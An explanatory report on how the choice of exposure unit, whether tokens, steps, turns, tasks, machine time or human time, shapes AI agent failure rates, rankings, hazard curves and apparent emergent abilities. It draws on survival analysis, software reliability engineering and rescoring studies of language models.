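# How the choice of unit creates or hides patterns in AI reliability data

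## What a failure rate counts, and what it divides by

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task one action at a time. Agents often fail, and the people who build or test them report how often as a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the amount of activity in which they could have occurred. Statisticians call that denominator the exposure. Older fields of engineering have mostly agreed on a denominator. The US aviation regulator, for instance, sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. AI has no such convention. Researchers report failures per token, per step, per turn, per task, per hour of running time and per hour of equivalent human work. The same record can support opposite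 conclusions depending on the unit.

In a hypothetical log, an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 40. Each run has 50 steps and 10 turns, adds 20,000 tokens of text, and lasts 30 minutes. A skilled person would take two hours to do each task.

| Unit of exposure | Total in the log | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 100 tasks | 0.4 per task |
| Step | 5,000 steps | 8 per 1,000 steps |
| Turn | 1,000 turns | 40 per 1,000 turns |
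| Token | 2 million tokens | 20 per million tokens |
| Wall-clock time | 50 hours | 0.8 per machine-hour |
| Human time | 200 hours | 0.2 per human-hour |

The table is based on the assumption that failed runs are as long as successful ones. In practice their lengths differ, and dropping the assumption changes some of these numbers a good deal.

### The units

A token is the piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes as one unit. Providers charge by the token, and token counts follow the amount of computation fairly closely, so they are useful for comparing systems on a fixed budget. The analyst still has to decide whether to count text that the model rereads. The 20,000 tokens in the log are new text, 400 per step. If the software sends the whole history back to the model before every step, the model also reads 490,000 tokens of old text in each run.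 Counting those tokens lowers the rate from 20 failures per million tokens to about 0.8.

A step is one action of an agent, or one checkable operation in a longer task. Engineers count steps when they debug, and when a rule has to hold at every action. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety measures, gives "never execute unapproved code" as an example. For deciding whether to release a system in a high-risk field, it recommends whole-run measures, because harm there usually comes from a completed workflow. It advises reporting both step and whole-run measures, along with the number of steps before the first violation.

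Some researchers also use per-step figures to project success on longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a success rate of 0.42 for 8-step tasks and 0.24 for 100-step tasks. If every step had a 0.61 chance of success, only about 2% of 8-step tasks would succeed, so the projection presumably averages over systems with very different rates. The success rate per task can't be calculated from the mean per-step rate alone.

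A turn is one exchange between a user and a model, and it may contain many steps (five in the log). Turns are a suitable unit for chat products, where a person reads each reply. Many papers on agents use "turn" to mean what this report calls a step.

Benchmarks mostly count tasks, so someone has to decide what counts as one task, and that decision affects the failure rate. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share them out. If the log's owner paired the 100 tasks at random and counted each pair as one task that succeeds only when both halves do, the failure rate per task would rise from 0.4 to about 0.64, with no change in what the agent did.

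Wall-clock time is the time that passes while the AI system is running. An operator who has to staff a control room or plan for outages will want this unit, but it has drawbacks for research. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a study of automated research, explains that it mixes the model's own delay with the running time of the evaluation software and other overhead, and that several agents working in parallel can use far more computation in an hour than a single agent. The study measures its runs in cumulative input and output tokens instead.

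Human time is how long a skilled person needs for a task. Unlike quantities measured within a run, it is fixed for each task, so it stays at two hours whether the agent takes 50 steps or 500. It allows comparisons between quite different kinds of work and is clearly linked to the value of the labour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the human time of tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures how demanding a task is for people, not how long an AI runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

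### Errors and failed tasks

The numerator of a failure rate is also a choice. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "error" for a problem at a particular step and "failure" for the final outcome of a run. It examines 1,794 runs of coding agents, and 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Counting errors would therefore give a very different impression of the same agents' reliability than counting failed tasks.

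In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that operate websites and office software. The agents repaired 725 of these errors without help, so the rate is 1.1 errors per run if every error counts and 0.54 if only unrepaired errors count. Repairing every error did not guarantee success. Among runs with at least one error, agents completed the task 60% of the time when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some and about 21% when they repaired none.

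Studies also differ in what they count as an error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues count a step as an error only if it is a decision that changes the state of the task, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. A later step may still offset the error. Under this definition, a step that only reads a file cannot be an error, so it arguably should not count as exposure either. If half of the log's steps were reads, leaving them out would double any error rate per step.

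Some failures count even if the task succeeds. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent can recover from a malformed tool call, whereas an unauthorised disclosure of data is a safety failure whatever the final answer. They also found failures that were arguably not the agent's. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, a content filter at the model provider cut the run short, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had produced. Zhao, Li and colleagues faced a related problem and excluded from their analysis the 1,197 of 5,040 possible runs that ended abnormally or never finished. That is reasonable in a study of agent behaviour, but a customer would probably count those runs as failures.

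Pass/fail scoring also hides partial success. An agent that finishes eight of ten subtasks gets the same zero as one that finishes only one, so *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports a partial-credit score alongside the success rate.

A failure rate per step also depends on when a failure is taken to happen. Failed runs in the coding study had a median of 27 steps, but the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the agents mostly carried on after it. Wang and colleagues, looking at other systems, place the typical origin of a failure even earlier, at 18% of the run. If the failed runs in the invented log went wrong at the same relative point as the coding agents, around step 13 of 50, and we stop counting their steps there, the 40 failures fall over 3,520 steps instead of 5,000. The rate then rises from 8 to 11.4 per 1,000 steps, while the rate per task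 stays at 0.4.

### Hazard and the survival curve

A single rate also doesn't show how the risk changes during a run. To describe that, researchers use two ideas from survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event. The survival curve plots the probability of having had no failure against exposure. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next small unit of exposure, given no failure so far.

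In the log, the survival curve falls from 1 to 0.6 at step 50. If the hazard is the same at every step, it is about 1.02%, because 0.9898^50 is about 0.6. About 77% of runs would then reach step 25 without failing. That hazard is about 10 failures per 1,000 steps, rather than the 8 in the table, because a run stops adding to the exposure once it fails.

A different agent might have a hazard of 5% on each of its first ten steps and zero afterwards. Its survival curve falls to 0.6 by step 10 and stays flat. A log that records only whether each task succeeded would be the same for both agents.

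One also can't tell from the log whether every task had a 40% chance of failure, or whether 40 tasks were certain to fail and the other 60 were certain to succeed. Running each task repeatedly would distinguish the two cases. Rabanser and colleagues propose a consistency score for this, which squares the difference between each task's success and failure rates and averages the results over all tasks. With enough repeats, the score is 0.04 in the first case and 1 in the second. Actual agents seem to fall in between. METR reports that on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

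### What makes a task long

The 2026 literature on agent reliability suggests that no single count adequately measures how long a task is, so agreeing on one may not avoid these problems.

Wang and colleagues discuss a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes but made only two changes to the outside world, the new account name and the misdirected message. The agent's failure rate is one in 98 if we count every action, but two out of two if we count only the outside changes, which are what mattered.

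The paper defines a task as long if its outcome depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. This definition involves no count. Benchmarks emphasise different parts of it. The paper contrasts Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business whose runs exceed 20 million tokens but require simple decisions, with RE-Bench, a set of research tasks with time budgets of up to eight hours. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that the software around a model can summarise or discard old material between steps, so even a task with a large total token count may need only a short input at each step.

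Counting the steps an agent actually took also distorts the failure rate, because failure makes runs longer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a task that requires twenty steps and takes eighty because the agent keeps failing at parts of it. If the task then fails, the rate is 12.5 per 1,000 steps, compared with 50 for a direct attempt that failed after twenty, so the wasted steps make the agent look more reliable. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) instead defines a task's length as the minimum number of effective actions an optimal agent would need. This removes the agent's inefficiency from the denominator, but somebody has to work out the optimal route, which is easier for purpose-built tasks than for ordinary work.

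Human time also avoids the floundering problem, but it is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. In a pilot study, Khanal and colleagues found that document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. In their main study, which covered 396 tasks, ten models and 23,392 runs, reliability appeared to fall much more with human time in software than in document processing. Between tasks of up to five human minutes and tasks of two hours or more, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

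### The patterns at issue

The choice of unit affects three kinds of pattern. One is a jump in ability from one model to the next. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and these abilities often seem to appear suddenly. How sudden the change looks may depend on whether the scorer marks whole answers or individual tokens.

In a January 2026 note, one of the main researchers behind METR's time horizon put its long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extend METR's measurements to November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, so its doubling rate alone doesn't give a rate of improvement per token or per machine-hour.

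The remaining pattern is how the risk of failure changes within a task, that is, whether an agent that has got through the first hour of work is more or less likely to fail in the next. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that this hazard is constant per minute of human time, but by 2026 he had concluded that it falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against human time are not enough to settle the question, because a hazard that rises within every task can produce the same curve if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

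## How a change of unit alters rankings, curves and trends

A change of unit can reverse the ranking of two agents, make steady progress look like a sudden jump, and make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Combining results from short and long tasks can also make the overall failure rate rise while the agent improves at both. These effects follow from arithmetic, and the examples below mostly use invented numbers to show how large they can be. The same effects could explain a pattern in published data, but confirming that they do requires recounting the data in more than one unit.

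### Rankings

Agent A is the agent in the hypothetical log. Agent B attempts the same 100 tasks and fails 45 of them. Each of its runs has 200 steps and 100,000 tokens but lasts only 10 minutes, so in total B takes 20,000 steps, uses 10 million tokens and runs for 16.7 hours.

| Unit of exposure | Failures, A | Failures, B | Successes, A | Successes, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
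| 1,000 steps | 8 | 2.25 | 12 | 2.75 |
| Million tokens | 20 | 4.5 | 30 | 5.5 |
| Machine-hour | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Human-hour | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.30 | 0.275 |

B's failure rate is slightly higher than A's per task, more than three times as high per machine-hour and less than a quarter as high per token. B fails 1.125 times as many tasks as A, so its failure rate per unit is lower than A's whenever it uses more than 1.125 times as many of those units per task. It uses five times as many tokens per task as A and a third of the machine time. The ranking per human hour is the same as the ranking per task, because both agents do the same tasks and the human hours are therefore equal.

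The success columns show why a low failure rate per token may have little value. With 10 million tokens, A could attempt 500 tasks and complete 300, while B would complete 55. B has few failures per token mainly because it attempts few tasks per token. Per machine-hour, B fails more often but also completes 2.75 times as many tasks. If failures do no damage beyond the wasted effort, a customer with limited tokens should choose A despite its higher failure rate per token, and a customer with limited time should choose B despite its higher failure rate per machine-hour.

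Failures per token or per step are more useful when each action is a separate chance to do harm and the agent doesn't control how much it does. An agent that monitors a company's network around the clock might be an example.

In British transport statistics, the ranking of walking and cycling by death rate changes with the unit. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the UK Parliament, 12 cyclists and 4 pedestrians died per 100 million journeys in Great Britain in 2000, so a bicycle trip was about three times as deadly as a walk. The Department for Transport's *TSGB 2015* (2015) counts deaths per billion kilometres, averaged over 2005 to 2014, and gives pedestrians a slightly higher rate than cyclists, 28 against 26. The position of flying changes even more. Air passengers died at a rate of 0, 6 and 4 per 100 million journeys in 1998, 1999 and 2000, while the rate for car users was 4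 in each year. Per billion kilometres, the rate is 2 for cars and negligible for air.

These comparisons are loose because the periods differ, and the Department for Transport's *Modal comparisons* (2024) warns that coverage and the definition of an accident vary between modes. I would put no weight on the gap between 28 and 26. Still, risk per journey and risk per kilometre suit different decisions. Someone choosing how to travel from London to Edinburgh should compare risks over the same distance, whereas someone deciding whether to make a typical flight or a typical drive would want the risk per journey.

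### Compounding

Suppose a task succeeds only if every step does, and each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing a task of L steps is then p^L. An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one with a 99.9% rate completes it 90% of the time.

The difference between an agent that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right can look small or large depending on the length of the test. On a 10-step task, their success rates are 90% and 99%. On a 1,000-step task, they are about 0.004% and 37%. An agent with a per-step success rate of p succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second. When errors are rare, this length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so cutting errors tenfold makes it about ten times longer.

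The same formula affects how progress looks over time. In the table, each new version of an agent makes half as many errors per step as the last.

| Version | Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 2% | 17 steps |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 3 | 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 4 | 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 5 | 99.75% | 78% | 277 steps |
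| 6 | 99.875% | 88% | 554 steps |

A chart of success per step would show progress slowing to almost nothing. On the 100-step task, success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The task length that the model completes half the time doubles with every version. One can calculate any of these three columns from any other.

The fast part of the middle curve also depends on which test the developer uses. Version 1 already completes 66% of 10-step tasks, while version 6 completes only 29% of 1,000-step tasks. A 10-step benchmark would therefore show little of the improvement, and a 1,000-step benchmark would show almost none until the last few versions. Some researchers explain emergent abilities this way.

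Exponential growth in task length can still be a real improvement. In this example the error rate halves each time, which may be hard to keep up. But a doubling in the length of task an agent can complete need not mean that something new has happened inside the model, since a steady percentage cut in errors has the same effect.

Success per step is comparable between agents only if their steps are of similar size. If a logging tool splits every step in two, a success rate of 99% per step becomes about 99.5%, even though the agent completes exactly the same tasks. Under a constant hazard, agent A succeeds at 98.98% of its steps and agent B at 99.70%, but B completes fewer tasks because it takes four times as many steps per task.

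The steps in a real run may not be independent. Wang and colleagues give a more general formula that multiplies together a separate chance of survival for each step, and each chance may depend on what happened earlier in the run.

### Changing the clock

So far the examples have used a constant hazard. Whether a hazard is constant also depends on the unit.

Let t be exposure in the old unit, such as steps, and let u be exposure in the new one, such as tokens. Suppose that u = g(t), where g is a smooth function that always increases. A run that has reached t without failing has also reached g(t) without failing, so the survival curve keeps its heights while the horizontal axis stretches or shrinks. The chance of failing during a short interval must be the same in both units:

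h_u(u) du = h_t(t) dt, and therefore h_u(u) = h_t(t) / g′(t).

Here h_t and h_u are the hazards in the old and new units, and g′(t) is the number of new units per old unit at point t in the run. If g′(t) is the same throughout, the new hazard is the old one multiplied by a constant. If g′(t) changes during the run, the hazard changes shape.

If Agent A's hazard is constant, it is about 1.02% per step, or about 25 failures per million new tokens. But if we also count the old text that the model rereads, step 1 involves 400 tokens and step 50 involves 20,000, so the hazard per token falls from about 25 per million to 0.5 per million. Two analysts could therefore both count correctly and disagree, with the one who counts all tokens concluding that the agent becomes fifty times safer during the run and the one who counts steps or new tokens concluding that its risk stays the same.

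The total number of tokens in this example grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The survival curve plotted against that total follows a Weibull distribution, a standard model in reliability engineering. Its formula is S(u) = exp(−(u/s)^k), where u is exposure, s sets the scale and k is the shape. The hazard falls with exposure if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. For Agent A, k is 1 when exposure is measured in steps and about 0.5 when it is measured in total tokens.

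Human time can distort comparisons between fields in a similar way. Khanal and colleagues record each task's expected number of tool calls as well as its human time, because software tasks need roughly three times as many calls as document-processing tasks of the same human length. If an agent succeeded at 99% of its calls in both fields, it would complete 92% to 96% of document tasks, which take 4 to 8 calls, and 78% to 86% of software tasks, which take 15 to 25 calls. Software would have several times as many failures per human-hour, even though the agent was equally reliable per call. The difference in calls could explain part of the gap that Khanal and colleagues found between the two fields, but this calculation doesn't show that it does.

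Any continuous survival curve also has a clock that makes it exponential. Let H(t) be the accumulated hazard, the total from the start of the run to exposure t. The survival curve is then S(t) = exp(−H(t)). If H itself is the measure of exposure, so that u = g(t) = H(t), then g′(t) = h_t(t). The new hazard is therefore h_t(t)/h_t(t), which is 1 wherever the old hazard is above zero. Duchesne (1999) uses this construction in *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis* to prove that a suitable clock always exists.

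One agent from the previous section has a 5% hazard on each of its first ten steps and none afterwards. Its accumulated hazard reaches 0.51 at step 10 and stays there. Agent A's accumulated hazard rises evenly and reaches 0.51 at step 50. If we measure each agent's time by its own accumulated hazard, both have a constant hazard of 1, even though their hazards per step follow very different patterns.

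Whether one agent's hazard is constant therefore depends partly on the choice of clock. A constant hazard becomes informative when researchers choose one clock in advance and find that many agents have constant hazards on it. No single clock could give both of the agents just described a constant hazard, because the ratio of their hazards changes at step 10. A group of agents can have constant hazards on a shared clock only if their hazards per step rise and fall in proportion to one another, and data could easily show that they don't.

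Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to test models of nerve cells. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* describes a method in which a model predicts a cell's firing rate at each moment, and researchers add up that rate between one firing and the next. If the model is right, the totals follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 1. One could test a model of agent failure in a similar way, provided the model came from different runs, because a time scale built from the same failure times it is supposed to explain will always produce an exponential curve.

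### Pooling

Suppose a new version of an agent lowers the failure rate from 10% to 8% on short tasks and from 60% to 50% on long ones. Perhaps because the agent has improved, its users also give it more long tasks, whose share rises from 10% to 50%. The overall failure rate then rises from 15% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%) to 29% (0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 50%).

Holding the mix of tasks fixed separates the two changes. With 10% long tasks throughout, the overall rate would have fallen from 15% to 12.2%. With 50% long tasks throughout, it would have fallen from 35% to 29%. These are relative improvements of 19% and 17%, so the choice of mix matters little here, as long as it stays the same.

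Measuring failures per hour of human time doesn't solve the problem and may hide it. If the short tasks take a person 15 minutes and the long ones four hours, 100 tasks involve 62.5 human-hours under the old mix and 212.5 under the new one. The failure rate per human-hour falls 43%, from 0.24 to 0.14, while the rate per task nearly doubles. Neither figure is close to the actual improvement. Even if the agent had not improved at all, its failure rate per human-hour would have fallen by 31%, because the long tasks have fewer failures per human-hour.

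Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *When Numbers Mislead Us (2025)* traces it to a 1951 article by Edward Simpson. It can occur when the groups of tasks are weighted differently in each agent's average. If two agents face the same mix of tasks, the one with the lower failure rate per task in every group must also have the lower rate overall.

That guarantee no longer holds when the agents use different amounts of whatever the unit measures. In the next example, agents C and D each attempt the same 50 short tasks and 50 long ones.

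| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 5 failures in 0.5 million tokens | 19 failures in 9.5 million tokens | 24 failures in 10 million tokens |
| Failures per million tokens | 10 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Agent D | 9 failures in 1 million tokens | 7 failures in 4 million tokens | 16 failures in 5 million tokens |
| Failures per million tokens | 9 | 1.75 | 3.2 |

Agent D has fewer failures per token than agent C on both short and long tasks, and fewer failures in total, but it has more failures per token overall. This happens because both agents have fewer failures per token on long tasks, and C uses 95% of its tokens on those tasks while D uses 80%. Giving both agents the same benchmark would not prevent this, because each agent's overall rate still depends on how it divides its tokens between short and long tasks.

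On some measures, the ranking of two competitors can reverse even when both are scored on the same mix of data. One such measure is AUROC, a common score for methods that try to detect when a language model is wrong. It is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix? (2026)* compares 595 pairs of such methods, using one model's saved answers to four benchmarks. In 238 pairs, the method that won on an equal mix of the benchmarks also won on each benchmark separately. In 62 of those, or about a quarter, the other method won under some different mix. Some of the reversals the paper examines also depended on the rule for marking the answers.

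When results from several benchmarks are pooled, AUROC compares right answers from one benchmark with wrong answers from another, so a method can score higher by recognising which benchmark is hard. Wang and colleagues report the same problem in predicting agent failures, where almost every comparison behind the pooled AUROC is between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, the predictions are barely better than chance at separating successful and failed attempts at the same task.

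Pooling tasks can also lower the measured hazard later in a run, because runs on the hardest tasks tend to fail first and leave a growing share of runs on easier ones. Statisticians call such hidden differences in difficulty "frailty".

Geographers call a closely related difficulty the modifiable areal unit problem. Rates and correlations based on counts by district depend on the districts' size and borders, and correlations generally increase as districts get larger. The modifiable temporal unit problem is the equivalent for time. For example, daily and monthly crime counts can show different trends. In agent logs, grouping steps into turns changes the size of the unit, and deciding where one task ends and the next begins moves the borders.

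### How reliability engineers choose a clock

In the 1970s, software engineers had to choose which measure of time to use in reliability models. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, distinguishes calendar time; clock time, which runs from the start to the end of a program's execution; and execution time, which the processor spends on the program itself. Until 1975, models of software reliability used only calendar time, and researchers kept finding that the best model varied from project to project.

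Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, proposed using execution time instead of calendar time. He reasoned that the stress that makes software fail comes from running it. If a program fails five times per hour of processor time, and testers run it for one hour in the first week and four hours in the second, weekly failures rise from 5 to 20 even though the program hasn't changed. A model that uses calendar time therefore has to account for the testers' habits as well as the program. According to Lyu, switching to execution time made the models much simpler and their predictions better.

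*Software Reliability Modeling*, a later paper by Musa, reports on one project that had 136 failures in about 25 hours of execution over 96 days. That is 5.4 failures per execution hour, or 1.4 per day. Neither average describes the program at the end of testing, because the programmers were fixing faults during testing. Musa's model estimated that the mean execution time to the next failure had grown from under an hour to about 20 hours. The model also converts execution time into calendar time, because a manager needs to know when the software will be ready.

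Musa had a physical reason for choosing execution time as the clock, and by the time of the later paper engineers had tried the model on more than 20 software systems. Lyu says there is substantial evidence that execution time outperforms calendar time. He is less keen on measuring reliability as the share of runs that succeed, partly because run lengths vary widely in many systems. The success rate per task, the usual score on agent benchmarks, has the same weakness.

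Many machines have no single obvious clock. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, give the example of aircraft, where age, flight hours and the number of landings all matter. Kordonsky and Gertsbakh (1993), in *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis*, proposed combining several clocks into a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to minimise the lifetime's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). In *System state monitoring and lifetime scales* (1995), they used such a sum, for instance of operating time, cycles and calendar time, to monitor the condition of critical systems.

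Gertsbakh, in *Kh. B. Kordonsky*, a memoir of his colleague, illustrates the idea with an invented device. A quarter of the devices fail after 1,000 hours and 5,000 cycles, half after 3,000 hours and 3,000 cycles, and a quarter after 5,000 hours and 1,000 cycles. Measured in hours alone or cycles alone, the lifetimes vary by a factor of five. But the sum of hours and cycles at failure is always 6,000, so its coefficient of variation is zero. If a replacement costs $1,000 and no failure is acceptable, an owner who tracks only hours must replace every device just before 1,000 hours, at $1 per hour. An owner who tracks the sum can replace each device just before the sum reaches 6,000, at about $0.47 per hour.

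Duchesne sets a stricter standard, calling a time scale ideal if an item's chance of surviving to a given age on that scale is the same whatever its history of use. In one of his illustrations, each pack of cigarettes ages a smoker by one day, so a 50-year-old who has smoked 3,650 packs is the same age on this scale as a 60-year-old who has never smoked. A low coefficient of variation doesn't guarantee that a scale is ideal, because the coefficient depends partly on which histories are in the sample.

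Duchesne applied the standard to data on 30 steel specimens that Kordonsky and Gertsbakh had analysed. Six groups of specimens went through different sequences of high-stress and low-stress cycles until they broke. The best weighted sum of the two cycle counts treats one high-stress cycle as equal to 6.77 low-stress ones, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 9. Duchesne plotted the specimens' lifetimes on this clock against features of their histories and found no trend. When he multiplied powers of the two counts together instead of adding them, a trend appeared, so that clock was not ideal. Yet the lifetimes fitted a Weibull distribution about equally well on both clocks, which suggests that a good fit to a standard curve is weak evidence that the unit is right.

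The search can also fail. For one set of aluminium specimens and one way of dividing the cycles into mild and severe, neither the best sum nor the best product removed the differences between histories.

Whether the hazard is constant depends on the choice of scale, even among ideal scales. If the number of steps were an ideal scale for some set of agents, its square would be ideal too, but the hazard would have a different shape on each. The shape matters only to someone with a reason to treat equal intervals on a particular scale as equal. An employer who pays by the hour and a developer who pays by the token both have such a reason.

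Different kinds of failure in one machine may also need different units. *Alternative scales in reliability models for a repairable system* (Syamsundar, Naikan and Wu, 2020) cites a study of cars which concluded that random failures depend on time and wear depends on mileage. The same is plausibly true of AI agents. Network outages should depend on wall-clock time, mistaken actions on the number of steps, and problems with an overfull input on the number of tokens. If so, no single unit would suit a log that counts all failures together.

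Two of Duchesne's requirements are hard for agent data to meet. One is that patterns of use must vary widely. In the steel data, the ratio of high-stress to low-stress cycles ranged from 0.05 to 18, which is why 30 specimens were enough. If every run of an agent used exactly 400 tokens per step, we could not determine whether steps or tokens were the better clock, however much data we had.

The measure of use must also be external, meaning that it does not depend on whether or when the unit fails. Mileage usually qualifies because a driver's plans determine it. Human time also qualifies, but steps, tokens and running time often don't, because failure tends to make runs longer.

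## Emergent abilities and the scoring of whole answers

Some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly as the models get bigger. To test whether the scoring causes this, researchers have scored the same answers twice, once as whole answers and once by a smaller unit, such as the token, so any difference between the results comes from the scoring. Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024 and uses models far weaker than today's. It is still useful as evidence about scoring, but it doesn't show what current models can do.

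### A jump in arithmetic

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The researchers add that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their charts plots scores on a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding two three-digit numbers, against the amount of computation used in training. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stay close to zero until training reaches about 2 × 10^22 operations, at a size of 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and then rise sharply. Google's LaMDA models follow the same pattern, but their scores rise at 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters.

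Charts like this one usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, which affects how sudden the rise looks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes scores for three-digit addition from a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the small and medium models, and by about 19 points per doubling between the medium and large ones. Measured per extra billion parameters, the rise was 1 point and then only 0.4. Progress therefore appears to speed up on a logarithmic axis and slow down on an ordinary one.

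Wei and colleagues also warned that counting a long answer only when every part is right could hide small improvements as they build up. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Among small models, the probability given to the right answers rose with model size while scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring method was "at best an incomplete explanation" for sudden jumps in scores, partly because similar jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests.

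### From smooth loss to sudden accuracy

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this warning into a general explanation. It starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, and the argument assumes for illustration that it follows a power law:

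loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability of getting one token right is therefore

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α).

If the answer has L tokens and the scorer requires all of them, accuracy is roughly p^L, the compounding formula from the previous section:

accuracy(N) ≈ exp(−L(N/c)^α).

The scorer could instead use token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If we ignore insertions and deletions, its average is about L(1 − p), so it falls in proportion to the error rate per token.

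Suppose the loss halves each time a model becomes ten times larger, going from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15. The chance of getting a token right then rises from 55% to 74% to 86%. On five-token answers, the average number of edits falls from 2.3 to 1.3 to 0.7, while accuracy rises from 5% to 22% to 47%.

Under the formula, longer answers don't make the rise any steeper on a logarithmic axis. Requiring L correct tokens instead of one has the same effect as making the model smaller by a factor of L^(1/|α|), which shifts the curve along that axis without changing its shape. In the example, a model needs to be about 210 times larger to reach a given accuracy on five-token answers than on one-token answers. Whole-answer scoring mainly adds a long flat stretch before the rise, which makes the rise look sudden.

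The addition scores that Berti and colleagues quote fit this account reasonably well. If each answer had three digits and errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the models got 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The improvement per doubling in size would then be 19 points between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so progress would no longer speed up. This conversion is rough because some of the sums have four digits, one token can hold several digits, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't really independent.

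### Rescoring language models and vision models

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two worked examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped between the smaller models and the largest when the right answer had four or five digits. When they counted token edits in the same outputs, they found steady improvement with model size.

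They then gave the models more questions. Small tests often can't detect low accuracy, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On the larger tests, every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence that the smaller models had partly learned arithmetic before their scores showed it. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth throughout, because the experiment had no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a sudden change in that range would look the same as a gradual one. Berti and colleagues also object that the claimed match between the formula and the data lacks error bounds or statistical tests.

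For many other models, the researchers could use only published results, so they surveyed the metrics in BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if emergent abilities belong to the models, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities included jumps under only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, and two of these, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. Exact string match gives credit only if the output is identical to the target, and multiple choice grade only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. The 92% would be less striking if these two metrics also produced most of BIG-Bench's scores.

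An automatic measure gave a similar result, with possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. It divides the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues consider the survey's cut-off of 100 for a possible jump far too strict. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5 on this measure, even though most people would call that a jump. Their objection is reasonable, but Wei's list doesn't depend on the cut-off and links jumps to about as many metrics.

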